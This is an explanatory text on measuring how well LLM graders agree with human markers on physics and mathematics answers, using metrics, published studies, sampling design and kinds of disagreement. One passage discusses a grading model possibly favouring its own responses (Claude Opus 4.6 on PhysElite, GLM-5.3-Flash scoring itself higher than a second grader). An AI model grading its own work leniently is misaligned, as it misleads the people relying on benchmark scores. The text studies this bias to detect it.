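All three graders are off by two marks on average. The average signed error is negative for the harsh grader and positive for the compressed one, which gives weak solutions too many marks. It is zero for the erratic grader, whose errors cancel. When questions carry different numbers of marks, researchers often divide each error by the marks available to get a fractional error.

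Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of marks (the average product of their deviations from their own means) divided by both standard deviations:

r = cov(g, h)/(s_g × s_h)

The correlation equals 1 whenever the points (hᵢ, gᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. The harsh grader, which takes two marks off every solution (g = h − 2), and the compressed grader (g = h/2 + 5) therefore both have a correlation of 1 with the examiner.

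Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of marks. If no marks are tied, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a solution's two ranks. The erratic grader reverses the order of the first two solutions and of the next two. This gives four rank differences of size 1, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but counts each disagreement by its squared size. Unweighted kappa treats a difference of one mark like a difference of ten, and would give the harsh grader −0.19 because none of its marks match exactly. The weighted version is

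weighted kappa = 1 − (average of (gᵢ − hᵢ)² over the solutions)/(average of (gᵢ − hⱼ)² over all pairs i, j)

The denominator is the squared difference expected if the grader's marks were shuffled at random among the solutions. For the harsh grader the two averages are 4 and 20, so weighted kappa is 0.80. The same quantity can be written as

weighted kappa = 2cov(g, h)/(s_g² + s_h² + (mean of g − mean of h)²)

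Unlike Pearson's correlation, this falls when the two sets of marks have different means or different spreads.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between solutions. One common version, ICC2, is

ICC2 = variance between solutions/(variance between solutions + variance between markers + residual variance)

With k markers and n solutions, researchers estimate the intraclass correlation from a two-way analysis of variance as (R − E)/(R + (k − 1)E + k(C − E)/n), where R, C and E are the mean squares for solutions, markers and residual error. For the examiner and the harsh grader, these are 20, 10 and 0, so the estimate is 20/24, or 0.83. Another version leaves out the variance between markers and would give the same pair a 1, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

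Adding two marks corrects the harsh grader, and doubling the mark and subtracting ten corrects the compressed one. No rescaling can correct the erratic grader, yet its weighted kappa is higher than the compressed grader's. A low weighted kappa is therefore easier to interpret alongside a correlation. If the correlation is high, the grader is probably using the scale differently from the examiner. If the correlation is also low, the grader's marks do not reliably separate good solutions from bad ones.

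### High correlation without low marks

Real graders show similar patterns. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had LLMs use a mark scheme to grade three ChatGPT-4o solutions to each of 18 undergraduate physics questions. For each grader, they fitted a straight line to predict its percentage mark from the human mark.

| Grader | Slope | Intercept | Pearson | Mean absolute error |
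|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 16.9 | 0.81 | 12.6% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 30.7 | 0.92 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.90 | 9.6 | 0.92 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 9.5% |

The intercept is the mark that the line predicts for a solution the human gave zero. ChatGPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost the same average error, but ChatGPT-5.1 resembles the compressed grader. Its line runs from 31% for a zero-mark solution to almost 100% for a perfect one. With a pass mark of 40%, the line predicts that ChatGPT-5.1 would pass a solution that the human gave 14%. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the whole scale, but its marks follow the human marks less closely. ChatGPT-5.1 would be the better choice for ranking solutions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for applying a fixed pass mark without recalibration.

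The older Gemini 2.0 Flash had a correlation of 0.83 when it graded without the mark scheme, but its intercept was 74%. Reporting only the correlation would make it look like a better grader than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Average error also depends on how many solutions are fully correct, just as observed agreement depends on prevalence. When Donaldson and colleagues tested graders on handwritten solutions, most had almost no error on perfect solutions and much more on flawed ones. A grader that makes no errors on perfect solutions and is off by 15% of the marks on flawed ones would have a mean absolute error of 7.5% if half the solutions were perfect, but 1.5% if 90% were.

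One of the flawed solutions used 0.16 metres for the distance between two plates instead of the given 0.15 metres. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and awarded 4 marks out of 5, giving credit for later steps that followed correctly from the wrong number. The human marker awarded 1, judging that the error invalidated the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it. Both identified the mistake but, like the professors in Moore's study of proof marking, differed on how serious it was.

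### Five graders and 1,922 physics questions

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* reports a much larger comparison, by researchers at Durham University. They used 771 questions from the university's physics exams and 1,151 curriculum questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the results may not carry over to students' work.

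The people who set the exam questions also marked the answers. Three markers graded every curriculum answer, using the reference answer but not the official mark scheme. They were unanimous on 76.7% of the questions. On another 20.5%, two of the three agreed, and the researchers used the majority mark as the reference mark. On the remaining 2.8%, all three gave different marks, and the researchers used the rounded average.

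Five LLMs then graded the same answers, each giving a whole number of marks without written reasoning. The university doesn't release its exam solutions, so the LLMs graded the exam answers without them. The researchers also averaged the five marks to form a "committee". The table gives each grader's fractional error as a percentage of the available marks, followed by its Spearman correlation with the human marks.

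| Grader | Exams, no solution | Curriculum, no solution | Curriculum, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.6%, 0.65 | 13.1%, 0.80 | 8.3%, 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.2%, 0.69 | 12.0%, 0.82 | 6.5%, 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8%, 0.63 | 9.2%, 0.85 | 7.0%, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0%, 0.61 | 18.5%, 0.72 | 11.2%, 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 | 22.6%, 0.64 | 11.2%, 0.82 | 10.1%, 0.83 |
| Committee | 21.6%, 0.70 | 12.7%, 0.85 | 8.3%, 0.89 |

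Giving the graders an official solution reduced every grader's error and improved how each one ranked the answers, though Grok 4.1 gained little. Weighted kappa rose from 0.78–0.87 to 0.85–0.91 across the graders. A deliberately false solution, discussed in a later section, increased all five graders' errors.

The curriculum results are weaker evidence about partial credit than the number of questions suggests, because most of those questions carry only one or two marks. On a one-mark question, the fractional error is either 0 or 1, so its average is the rate of disagreement. On the exam questions, most of which carry three to six marks, the graders were off by 20% to 25%, or about one mark on a five-mark question. But these graders had no solution to work from, and their measured errors include any inconsistency in the single human marker's marks.

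The researchers compare the graders' curriculum errors with a human figure of 5.1%, the average distance between one marker and the reference mark. All five graders did worse. But the human figure has the advantage described earlier, because each marker helped set the reference. When two markers agree and the third differs by d, the average distance from the majority is d/3. Two of the three pairs of markers differ by d, so the average distance between two markers is twice that, 2d/3.

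The markers therefore differed from each other by about 10% of the available marks. When given the solution, Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the reference by 6.5% on average. The markers differed from the reference by 5.1% on average, so the model's average difference from individual markers was at most 11.6%, only slightly more than the markers' difference from each other.

On the exams, averaging the five graders' scores gave a larger error than using Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The Durham study also tested whether disagreement among the graders shows which answers a person should check. On curriculum questions graded without a solution, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement accounted for 59% of the total error in the averaged scores. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.85 on these questions, but only 0.40 on exam questions.

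Part of that 0.85 comes from averaging the graders' marks. If three graders award the mark on a one-mark question and two don't, the committee's mark is 0.6. The human mark is nearly always 0 or 1, so the committee's error is nearly always 0.6 or 0.4. A majority vote would give 1, which has no error if the human mark is also 1.

Essays gave the opposite result to structured questions. After seeing example essays with their marks, the LLMs averaged 64.0 out of 100, close to the human average of 66.3. The LLM committee was only 3.2 marks from the average human mark for each script, while two human markers typically differed by 6.8. But the committee's Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.03, so it matched the overall level of the marks without ranking the scripts in the same order. The human markers hardly agreed on an order either, with an intraclass correlation of 0.035, so these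 marks can't show whether the LLMs would rank essays well against a reliable standard.

### Half a mark for an entropy formula

About two thirds of the problems in *PhysElite*, the collection of olympiad physics problems, have symbolic expressions as answers. Three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) each break a response's derivation into its main steps and give each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. They assess the response's own method and don't require it to follow the reference solution. The process score is the average over the steps and the three graders.

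To test these scores, experts graded 800 responses, 400 of them twice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error between the LLMs' average and the human score was 0.07 for problems with numerical answers, 0.08 for equations, 0.09 for symbolic answers, and 0.12 for qualitative conclusions. The error varied more by subject, from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics.

These are errors in marking the derivation, even though the study groups them by the type of final answer. They don't mean that the graders misjudged 9% of the symbolic answers. In a derivation with five steps, a dispute over whether one step deserves 1 or 0.5 changes the score by 0.1, which is about the average error. The two experts' agreement of 0.95 can't be compared directly with these errors because it is an agreement rate.

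One disagreement concerned two identical balls, at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀, that exchange heat with each other but not with their surroundings. The response correctly gave the final temperature as 3T₀/2. For the entropy change of each ball, it used

ΔS = mc ln(T_final/T_initial)

where m is the ball's mass and c its specific heat capacity. The two changes are mc ln(3/2) and mc ln(3/4), which add up to mc ln(9/8). GPT-5.2 and the human expert both accepted this final answer.

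But GPT-5.2 gave the entropy step only 0.5, because the response hadn't described a reversible path. Entropy change is defined as the integral of dQ/T (heat divided by temperature) along such a path, and heat flowing directly from a hot ball to a cold one is not reversible. The expert gave full credit because entropy depends only on the initial and final states, so the standard formula already includes the result of that integral. The graders disagreed only about how much of the physics a student has to write down. A written rule is needed to settle this, as with the unlabelled Gaussian answer.

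The process scores are also used to rank models, and small grading errors could affect the order. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, 49.6 out of 100, followed by Grok-4.2 with 47.6, although Grok-4.2 gets more final answers right. Claude Opus 4.6 is also one of the three graders. If it marked its own derivations six points too generously, its average would rise by two points, enough to explain its lead. Averaging over more than 11,000 problems would nearly eliminate errors that vary at random between responses, but it would not remove a consistent bias like this. In a smaller experiment with tools, the researchers excluded graders from the same model family as the model being tested.

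### Accurate rankings from unreliable grades

Researchers can measure a grader's agreement with humans on single solutions (item-level agreement) or on the average scores of whole models (system-level agreement). *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) provides evidence of both. Its IMO-Bench benchmarks, developed at Google DeepMind, are based on the International Mathematical Olympiad and have separate LLM graders for short answers and proofs, both built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

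In a test, the short-answer grader marked 800 solutions, one at a time. It correctly accepted 517 and correctly rejected 274, with eight false rejections and one false acceptance, so it was right on 791, or 98.9%. The paper describes this figure as the grader's accuracy on correct answers, but it is the accuracy on all 800 solutions. The counts give a sensitivity of 98.5% (accuracy on correct answers) and a specificity of 99.6% (accuracy on incorrect answers).

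The problems were also designed to be easy to grade. In one, solvers originally had to find every list of 2,025 integers satisfying a condition. In the revised version, they give the sum of the integers, a single number. The result is good evidence for grading short olympiad answers, but weaker evidence for grading physics formulas with unstated conventions.

For proofs, the grader receives a reference solution and marking guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Human experts can award any whole number from 0 to 7. Luong and colleagues averaged the grades each model received over 30 problems and compared the human and LLM averages. Across 14 public models, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems tested on the advanced problems, it was 0.87.

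The internal systems' correlation could be lower even if their proofs were no harder to grade. With only 14 models, the usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.93 runs from about 0.79 to 0.98, which includes 0.87. Correlations also tend to be lower when the systems have similar scores.

Despite these high correlations, the researchers recommend using the proof grader alongside human checks when individual grades matter. In one case, a solution used a novel method but left a condition out of a key lemma. The human awarded 6 points because the gap was easy to fill, but the LLM marked the whole solution wrong. The LLM also missed logical errors, such as inferring B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C.

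Averaging hides such mistakes because errors in opposite directions cancel, as most did in the first section's two-by-two table. Suppose 15 of a model's 30 proofs are perfect and 15 are worthless, so its true score is 50%. A grader that reversed every grade would also give it 50%. If the errors on single proofs are instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error in a model's average over m proofs has standard deviation σ/√m. This is about 5.5 percentage points for σ = 30 points and m = 30.

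How much this matters depends on how far apart the true scores are. If s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e that of the errors, and the two are unrelated, the expected correlation is

r = s/√(s² + e²)

| What the researchers compare | Spread of true scores (s) | Spread of errors (e) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proofs | 40 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Averages of very different models | 15 | 5.5 | 0.94 |
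| Averages of similar models | 5 | 5.5 | 0.67 |

The grader is equally accurate in every row of this invented example. It ranks a varied group of models well but has trouble separating models with similar scores. The models that Luong and colleagues tested had human-graded scores on the advanced problems ranging from 2.9% to 65.7%, so a correlation of 0.93 across them doesn't show that the grader could separate two models a few points apart.

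*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same proof grader on 1,000 single proofs graded by human experts. It sorted the human grades into four bands (0, 1–3, 4–6 and 7), and the LLM chose the right band for 59.4% of the proofs. The LLM's mean absolute error was 17.6% of full marks. It can award only four different grades, so its error could not have been lower than 3.9%.

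The grader erred mostly on the generous side. If a grade of 6 or 7 counts as acceptance, it accepted 31.7% of the proofs that humans had given 5 or less and rejected 6.2% of those they had given 6 or 7. Such errors bias the average score but may not lower the correlation. If both rates were the same for every model, a model that really solved 10% of the problems would appear to solve 38%, and one that solved 60% would appear to solve 69%. Both scores would be too high and the gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 31, but the models would still be in the right order, and the correlation between real and apparent scores would be perfect.

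The actual inflation is probably smaller for weak models. The 1,000 proofs were chosen to include roughly equal numbers from each band, but a weak model produces more proofs that are entirely wrong, which are probably easier to reject. Estimating the effect on published scores would require the grader's error rates on each model's own proofs.

Dang and colleagues also found that the grader closest to the human grades isn't always the most useful. They built a system that writes a proof, grades it and tries again if the grader finds a fault. One version of their grader chose the right band for 49.8% of the 1,000 proofs and accepted 26.9% of the flawed ones. A stricter version chose the right band for only 28.1% and accepted 17.2% of the flawed proofs, but the system solved problems better with it. Accepting a flawed proof can end the search with a wrong answer, while rejecting a good one leads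 to another attempt.

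## Designing a validation study: sampling, uncertainty and adjudication

The statistics in the last two sections summarize samples of labelled answers, but a benchmark's users need to know how the grader behaves on unlabelled ones. How well a sample shows this depends on which answers the researchers drew, how many they drew, and how they handled conflicting verdicts. Researchers should make these choices before they see any results. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, did so for a test of how models reason about unfamiliar physical laws. Zhang put the marking criteria, prompts and expected results in one file and stored a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character.

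### Which answers the study is about

The population is the full set of answers to which the result should apply. For a benchmark, this usually means every response the grader will mark. Feng and colleagues evaluate 53 models, whose scores on test problems without figures run from 2.0% to 90.4%. Strong and weak models probably make different mistakes, so a grader validated on one model's responses may have different error rates on responses from the other models.

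In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection, so the rates in the sample estimate those in the population directly. Researchers who want to cover every model can instead draw a fixed number of responses from each. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* sampled 15 items from each of nine models for each kind of score, and spread each model's items over the LLM grader's verdicts and six scientific fields. The experts who labelled the items saw neither the model's name nor the grader's verdict.

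The sample should exclude answers the researchers used while writing the grader's prompt. The researchers will have revised the prompt until it handled those answers well, so the grader would look better on them than on new ones.

### What 98 out of 100 can establish

Suppose a grader matches the human label on 98 of 100 randomly drawn answers, the result that *UGPhysics* reports. The simplest 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the sample size. Here it runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that a statistical test would not reject given the data:

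(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)))/(1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. The grader could be making one error in 14 answers or fewer than one in 150.

The two separate error rates are even less certain. Suppose only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong and the grader rejects all 10. If its true false-acceptance rate is f, the chance of 10 correct rejections is (1 − f)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 26%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For n wrong answers and no false acceptances, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

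| Wrong answers, all rejected | Upper bound on false-acceptance rate | Random responses needed if half are right | Random responses needed if 95% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 | 200 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60 | 600 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 118 | 1,180 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 598 | 5,980 |

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, annotators would have to label about 6,000 responses from a strong model to show that the grader accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers.

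### Oversampling and reweighting

Researchers can reduce the amount of labelling needed by oversampling the answers most likely to reveal errors, such as rejected, hard or disputed ones. They then have to correct for the unequal chances of selection, so each labelled answer gets a weight of one divided by its probability of entering the sample.

Suppose a grader accepts 9,000 of 10,000 responses and rejects 1,000, and annotators label 200 from each group. Each accepted response in the sample then represents 45 responses, and each rejected one represents 5.

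| | Labelled | Weight | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 196 | 45 | 8,820 |
| Accepted but wrong | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| Rejected but right | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Rejected and wrong | 160 | 5 | 800 |

The weights reverse the conclusion about the grader:

| | Raw sample | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 89% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 98% |
| Specificity | 98% | 82% |

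The grader accepts almost one wrong answer in five and rarely rejects a right one, though the raw figures make it look strict, as if it caught nearly every wrong answer.

The reweighted specificity is also imprecise, because it depends on four false acceptances that each count 45 times. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 200 runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. Specificity could therefore be between 64% and 92%, even if the counts for rejected responses were exact.

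In this example, oversampling rejections improves the estimate of only one of the two error rates. The sample contains 40 false rejections, compared with about eight in a simple random sample of 400, but only four false acceptances, compared with about seven. To find more false acceptances, researchers could oversample accepted answers that a second grader rejects, or accepted answers to the hardest problems.

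*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* states that its agreement figures describe its stratified sample, not the average over the benchmark's raw output. Estimating that average requires weighting the agreement in each group by the group's share of the raw output. Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of selection, because the sample contains no items from it.

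### Several answers to one problem

The intervals above treat each answer as independent evidence, but answers to the same problem often aren't, because a grader that misreads the reference answer may misjudge all of them.

Suppose annotators label ten responses to each of ten problems, and the grader gets all ten responses to one problem wrong and everything else right. Observed agreement is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 83% to 94%. That interval treats the ten errors as independent, but they all come from one problem in ten, so they are much weaker evidence about the agreement rate than ten independent errors in a hundred responses would be.

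A bootstrap over problems takes this into account. The researchers draw ten problems at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the responses to each problem they draw, recalculate agreement, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. In this example it runs from 70% to 100%, because the difficult problem appears zero to three times in nearly every set of ten.

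With only ten problems, even this interval is rough, since true agreement can't be 100% when the sample contains errors. The method also fails if the grader makes no errors in the sample, because every draw then gives 100%. A cautious alternative is to use the zero-error formula with n set to the number of problems, which gives a bound on the share of problems where the grader makes any mistake.

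Researchers can estimate how many independent labels a sample is equivalent to by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per problem and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same problem. With ten answers to each of 20 problems and ρ = 0.3, the 200 labels are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Labelling one answer to each of 200 problems takes the same number of labels but gives a much more precise estimate.

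The same bootstrap can compare two models or two graders, as long as each draw keeps both scores for a problem together. The scientific-law study used 20,000 draws of its 118 tasks to compare GPT-6 with GPT-5.5. GPT-6 led by 14.2 points in recovering hidden laws (interval 8.9 to 19.7) and by 1.2 points in predictive fit (interval −1.5 to 4.0). The second interval includes zero, so this result doesn't establish that GPT-6 was better at predictive fit.

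### Testing whether a grader is as good as a human

Finding no significant difference between a grader and a human annotator doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small enough sample will almost never reveal a difference. A non-inferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the grader is worse by at least a chosen margin, and supports the grader only if the data rule this out.

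Suppose two physicists and a grader each judge 200 answers, and the second physicist's labels serve as the standard. The first physicist matches them on 188 answers and the grader on 186. The first physicist alone matches on eight answers, and the grader alone on six. The difference is one percentage point, with a standard error of

√(8 + 6 − (8 − 6)²/200)/200 = 1.9%

The one-sided 95% bound is 1.0 + 1.645 × 1.9, so the grader could be up to 4.1 points worse than the physicist. It passes with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of three, so the researchers must set the margin in advance, based on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for the benchmark.

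Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a version for tasks that have several annotators but no agreed correct label. It requires at least three annotators and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items. For right-or-wrong verdicts it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each answer, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the grader, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
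3. Let ρ_f be the proportion of answers on which the grader's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and ρ_h the proportion on which the annotator's is at least as high as the grader's. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is the margin.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, adjusting for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

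The margin represents the money and effort saved by not using a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. These values are too generous for checking formulas. The table shows how many verdicts a grader could contradict and still pass if three physicists agreed with each other on all 100 answers.

| Margin ε | Most errors allowed in 100 answers |
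|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 13 |

With the margin for experts, a grader could disagree with a unanimous panel on 13% of the answers and still qualify to replace a physicist. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, a grader that accepted everything would make only five errors, so it would pass at any margin of 0.10 or more. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for such imbalanced labels. They designed the test with more subjective tasks in mind, and none of their ten datasets involves checking whether two formulas match.

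*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses a margin that depends on how much the annotators disagree. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the LLM's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the LLM passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. If the annotators' alpha is 0.90, for example, the replacement must lower it by less than 0.01. For the three unanimous physicists, the margin is zero, so the grader with 13 errors fails.

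This version doesn't require the same annotators to label every item, which Omar and colleagues describe as a restriction of the earlier test. In their main simulations, which used four possible labels, 88% of the LLMs that were more accurate than the annotators passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate LLMs passed. A study that uses right-or-wrong labels needs more items.

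Both tests substitute human agreement for the truth, so neither can detect a bias that the grader and the annotators share. Omar and colleagues give checking a mathematics answer as an example of a task with a ground truth. When researchers have carefully adjudicated labels, measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity is more useful than testing whether it could replace one member of a panel.

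### Adjudicating more than the disagreements

To save time, researchers often ask a reviewer to look only at answers where the grader and the annotator differ. This can raise the grader's measured accuracy but never lower it. Suppose they agree on 95 of 100 answers, and the reviewer sides with the grader on three of the other five. The grader's measured accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. If both were wrong on four of the 95 answers the reviewer didn't see, the grader's true accuracy would be 94%.

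The remedy is to send the reviewer a random sample of the agreed answers as well. Mixing these with the disputed answers also improves the blinding, because a reviewer who knows that every case is a dispute can infer one verdict from the other and may begin to favour whichever side seems to be right more often.

### The validation of the PHYSICS grader

The validation of GLM-5.3-Flash, the LLM that grades the 2026 revision of *PHYSICS*, combines a synthetic test, a second grader and human adjudication.

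For the synthetic test, Feng and colleagues built responses from the reference answers, so they knew the correct verdict on every answer without an annotator. One answer in each response was the target. They left some targets unchanged and shifted some numbers by 0.5%, which is within the permitted tolerance. They made other targets wrong by doubling a value, multiplying a formula by 2, leaving the answer out, swapping two labelled parts, or hedging between a right and a wrong answer. The grader gave the expected verdict on 202 of 204 targets and on all 481 of the other answers that they copied unchanged. In both misses, it accepted a hedged answer given in words.

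This test takes few resources, and researchers can repeat it whenever they change the model or the prompt. It gives good evidence that the grader follows its written rules in clear cases, such as a capacitor formula with 4π in place of 2π. But the correct formulas are copies of the reference answers, so the test doesn't show whether the grader would recognize the equivalent form with 1/a − 1/b. The Wilson interval for 202 out of 204 runs from 96.5% to 99.7%, but it applies only to synthetic answers like these. Researchers could extend the test by using a computer algebra system to rewrite the correct formulas.

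For the second check, Feng and colleagues drew 200 problems at random and used real responses from one mid-ranked model, Qwen3.5-9B, which gave 476 answers to grade. The second grader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agreed with GLM-5.3-Flash on 445 of them (93.5%). In 29 of the 31 disagreements, GLM-5.3-Flash accepted the answer and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rejected it. Four human reviewers, who saw the graders only as A and B, sided with GLM-5.3-Flash in 27 cases and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in four.

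According to the reviewers' decisions, most of these disagreements arose because the second grader was too strict. At least 25 of its 29 rejections were mistakes, since the reviewers sided with it in only four cases. If the 31 cases are treated as independent, the interval for the share decided in GLM-5.3-Flash's favor runs from 71% to 95%. The paper gives only the four reviewers' combined decisions, so readers can't tell how often they agreed with one another.

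No person reviewed the 445 verdicts on which the two graders agreed. If all of them were right, GLM-5.3-Flash would have made four errors in 476 answers, an accuracy of 99.2%. If nine of them (2%) were wrong, it would have made 13 errors. Such shared errors are plausible because both graders compare each response with the same reference answers. The evaluation also doesn't pass figures to the grader, although about a quarter of the benchmark's problems include them.

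A modest amount of extra labelling would limit this uncertainty. If reviewers checked a random 60 of the 445 and found no errors, as many as 20 shared errors could remain at 95% confidence. If they checked 200 and found none, at most four could remain. They would also need responses from other models, because this sample doesn't show how the grader grades responses from the weakest or strongest of the 53 models.

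GLM-5.3-Flash is both a grader and one of the models on the benchmark. On the 602 test problems without figures, it gave its own responses a score of 85.5%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave them 80.6% (bootstrap interval over problems: 77.4% to 83.7%). Across four sets of problems, the gap ranged from 4.8 to 6.5 points. This may not be favouritism, because GLM-5.3-Flash was similarly lenient towards Qwen3.5-9B, accepting a net 27 more answers than the second grader did, or 5.7% of the total. The comparison is rough, because the scores count whole problems and the 5.7% counts single answers. Human review of the disputed verdicts on GLM-5.3-Flash's own responses would show whether its leniency was justified there too.

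### Why agreement between graders cannot replace human labels

Graders from different companies can agree almost perfectly. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same 50 solutions to problems based on the Putnam competition, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. Each pair agreed on at least 49 of the 50 solutions, with kappas between 0.96 and 1.00.

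Hao and colleagues conclude that the verdicts are stable across model families. The evidence supports this, although even perfect agreement on only 50 solutions would be consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 94%. But stability can't rule out errors that all three models share, as with the near-unanimous graders in the SageMath study. Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that comes from similar training data, the same prompt or the same faulty reference answer.

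Hao and colleagues have better evidence of correctness from a separate human audit of a random 10% of the full grading run. Precision and recall were both above 97%. Such an audit can reveal errors that all three models share, because it includes answers on which they agree.

Disagreements between graders help identify answers that a person should check, but the grader that is right more often in one set of disagreements may not be in the next. Zhang used one grader from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI's GPT family for three imagined physical worlds, and a human audit settled the cases where they disagreed.

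| Physical world | Disagreements | Claude right | GPT right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force proportional to velocity | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Every quantity decays by 1% per second | 18 | 12 | 6 |

If Claude had been equally likely to win a dispute in the first two worlds, a reversal this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The criteria, prompts and physics all differed between the worlds, so we can't tell from the table which caused the reversal. Zhang's graders were judging explanations and predictions, a broader task than comparing formulas. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that GLM-5.3-Flash, which won 27 of 31 disputes over one model's answers, would also win on another model's answers or under another prompt.

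## The kinds of answer on which graders and humans disagree

An agreement rate shows how often graders and humans agree, but not why they disagree. A stronger grader may recognize more equivalent formulas, but it can't resolve a disagreement about conventions, such as the one over the unlabelled Gaussian answer. The table groups disagreements over final answers into eight kinds, all of which can occur even when the reference answer is correct.

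| Kind | Reference answer | Response | Who usually errs | Would a written rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 5 hours | 5 | The grader, in either direction | Yes |
| Rounding | 0.3 m | 0.34 m | Neither | Yes |
| Unstated convention | 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a) | (ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(2(b − a)) | Neither | Yes, by choosing a convention |
| Approximation | (1 − βx/√(d² + x²))f/√(1 − β²) | (1 − βx/√(d² + x²))f | Depends on the problem | Yes, if it names the permitted approximations |
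| Long equivalent form | 2x/(1 + x)² | ½ sech²(½ ln x) | The side that rejects | No, it takes a calculation |
| Lost factor or sign | −2πεV/ln(a/b) | −2πεV/ln(b/a) | The side that accepts | No, it takes a calculation |
| Hedge | 0.0104 MeV/c | "≈ 0 (or 10 keV/c)" | The grader, by accepting | Yes |
| Part of an answer | E₁ = E₂ = Q/(2π(ε₁ + ε₂)r²) | E₁ = Q/(2π(ε₁ + ε₂)r²) | Neither | Yes |

Only a few small studies provide evidence on whether the grader or the human is wrong, and several rows are based solely on reasoning about how the disagreement arises.

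### The capacitor answers under written rules

Feng and colleagues give their grader six numbered rules. The grader copies the response's final answer for each part, explains whether it matches the reference, and answers yes or no. Dividing each capacitor formula by the reference answer shows which rule applies.

| Response | Response ÷ reference | Deciding rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)/(1/a − 1/b) | 1 | Rearrangements are correct | Accept |
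| 4π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a) | 2 | A different factor is incorrect | Reject |
| (ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(2(b − a)) | 1/(4π) | An unstated convention doesn't excuse a factor | Reject |
| The same, with "in Gaussian units" | 1 after conversion | A stated convention counts if the answers then agree exactly | Accept |

A grader should still reject a response that names its convention but makes another error. For example, if a response mentioned Gaussian units but gave (ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a), its answer would be twice too large after conversion.

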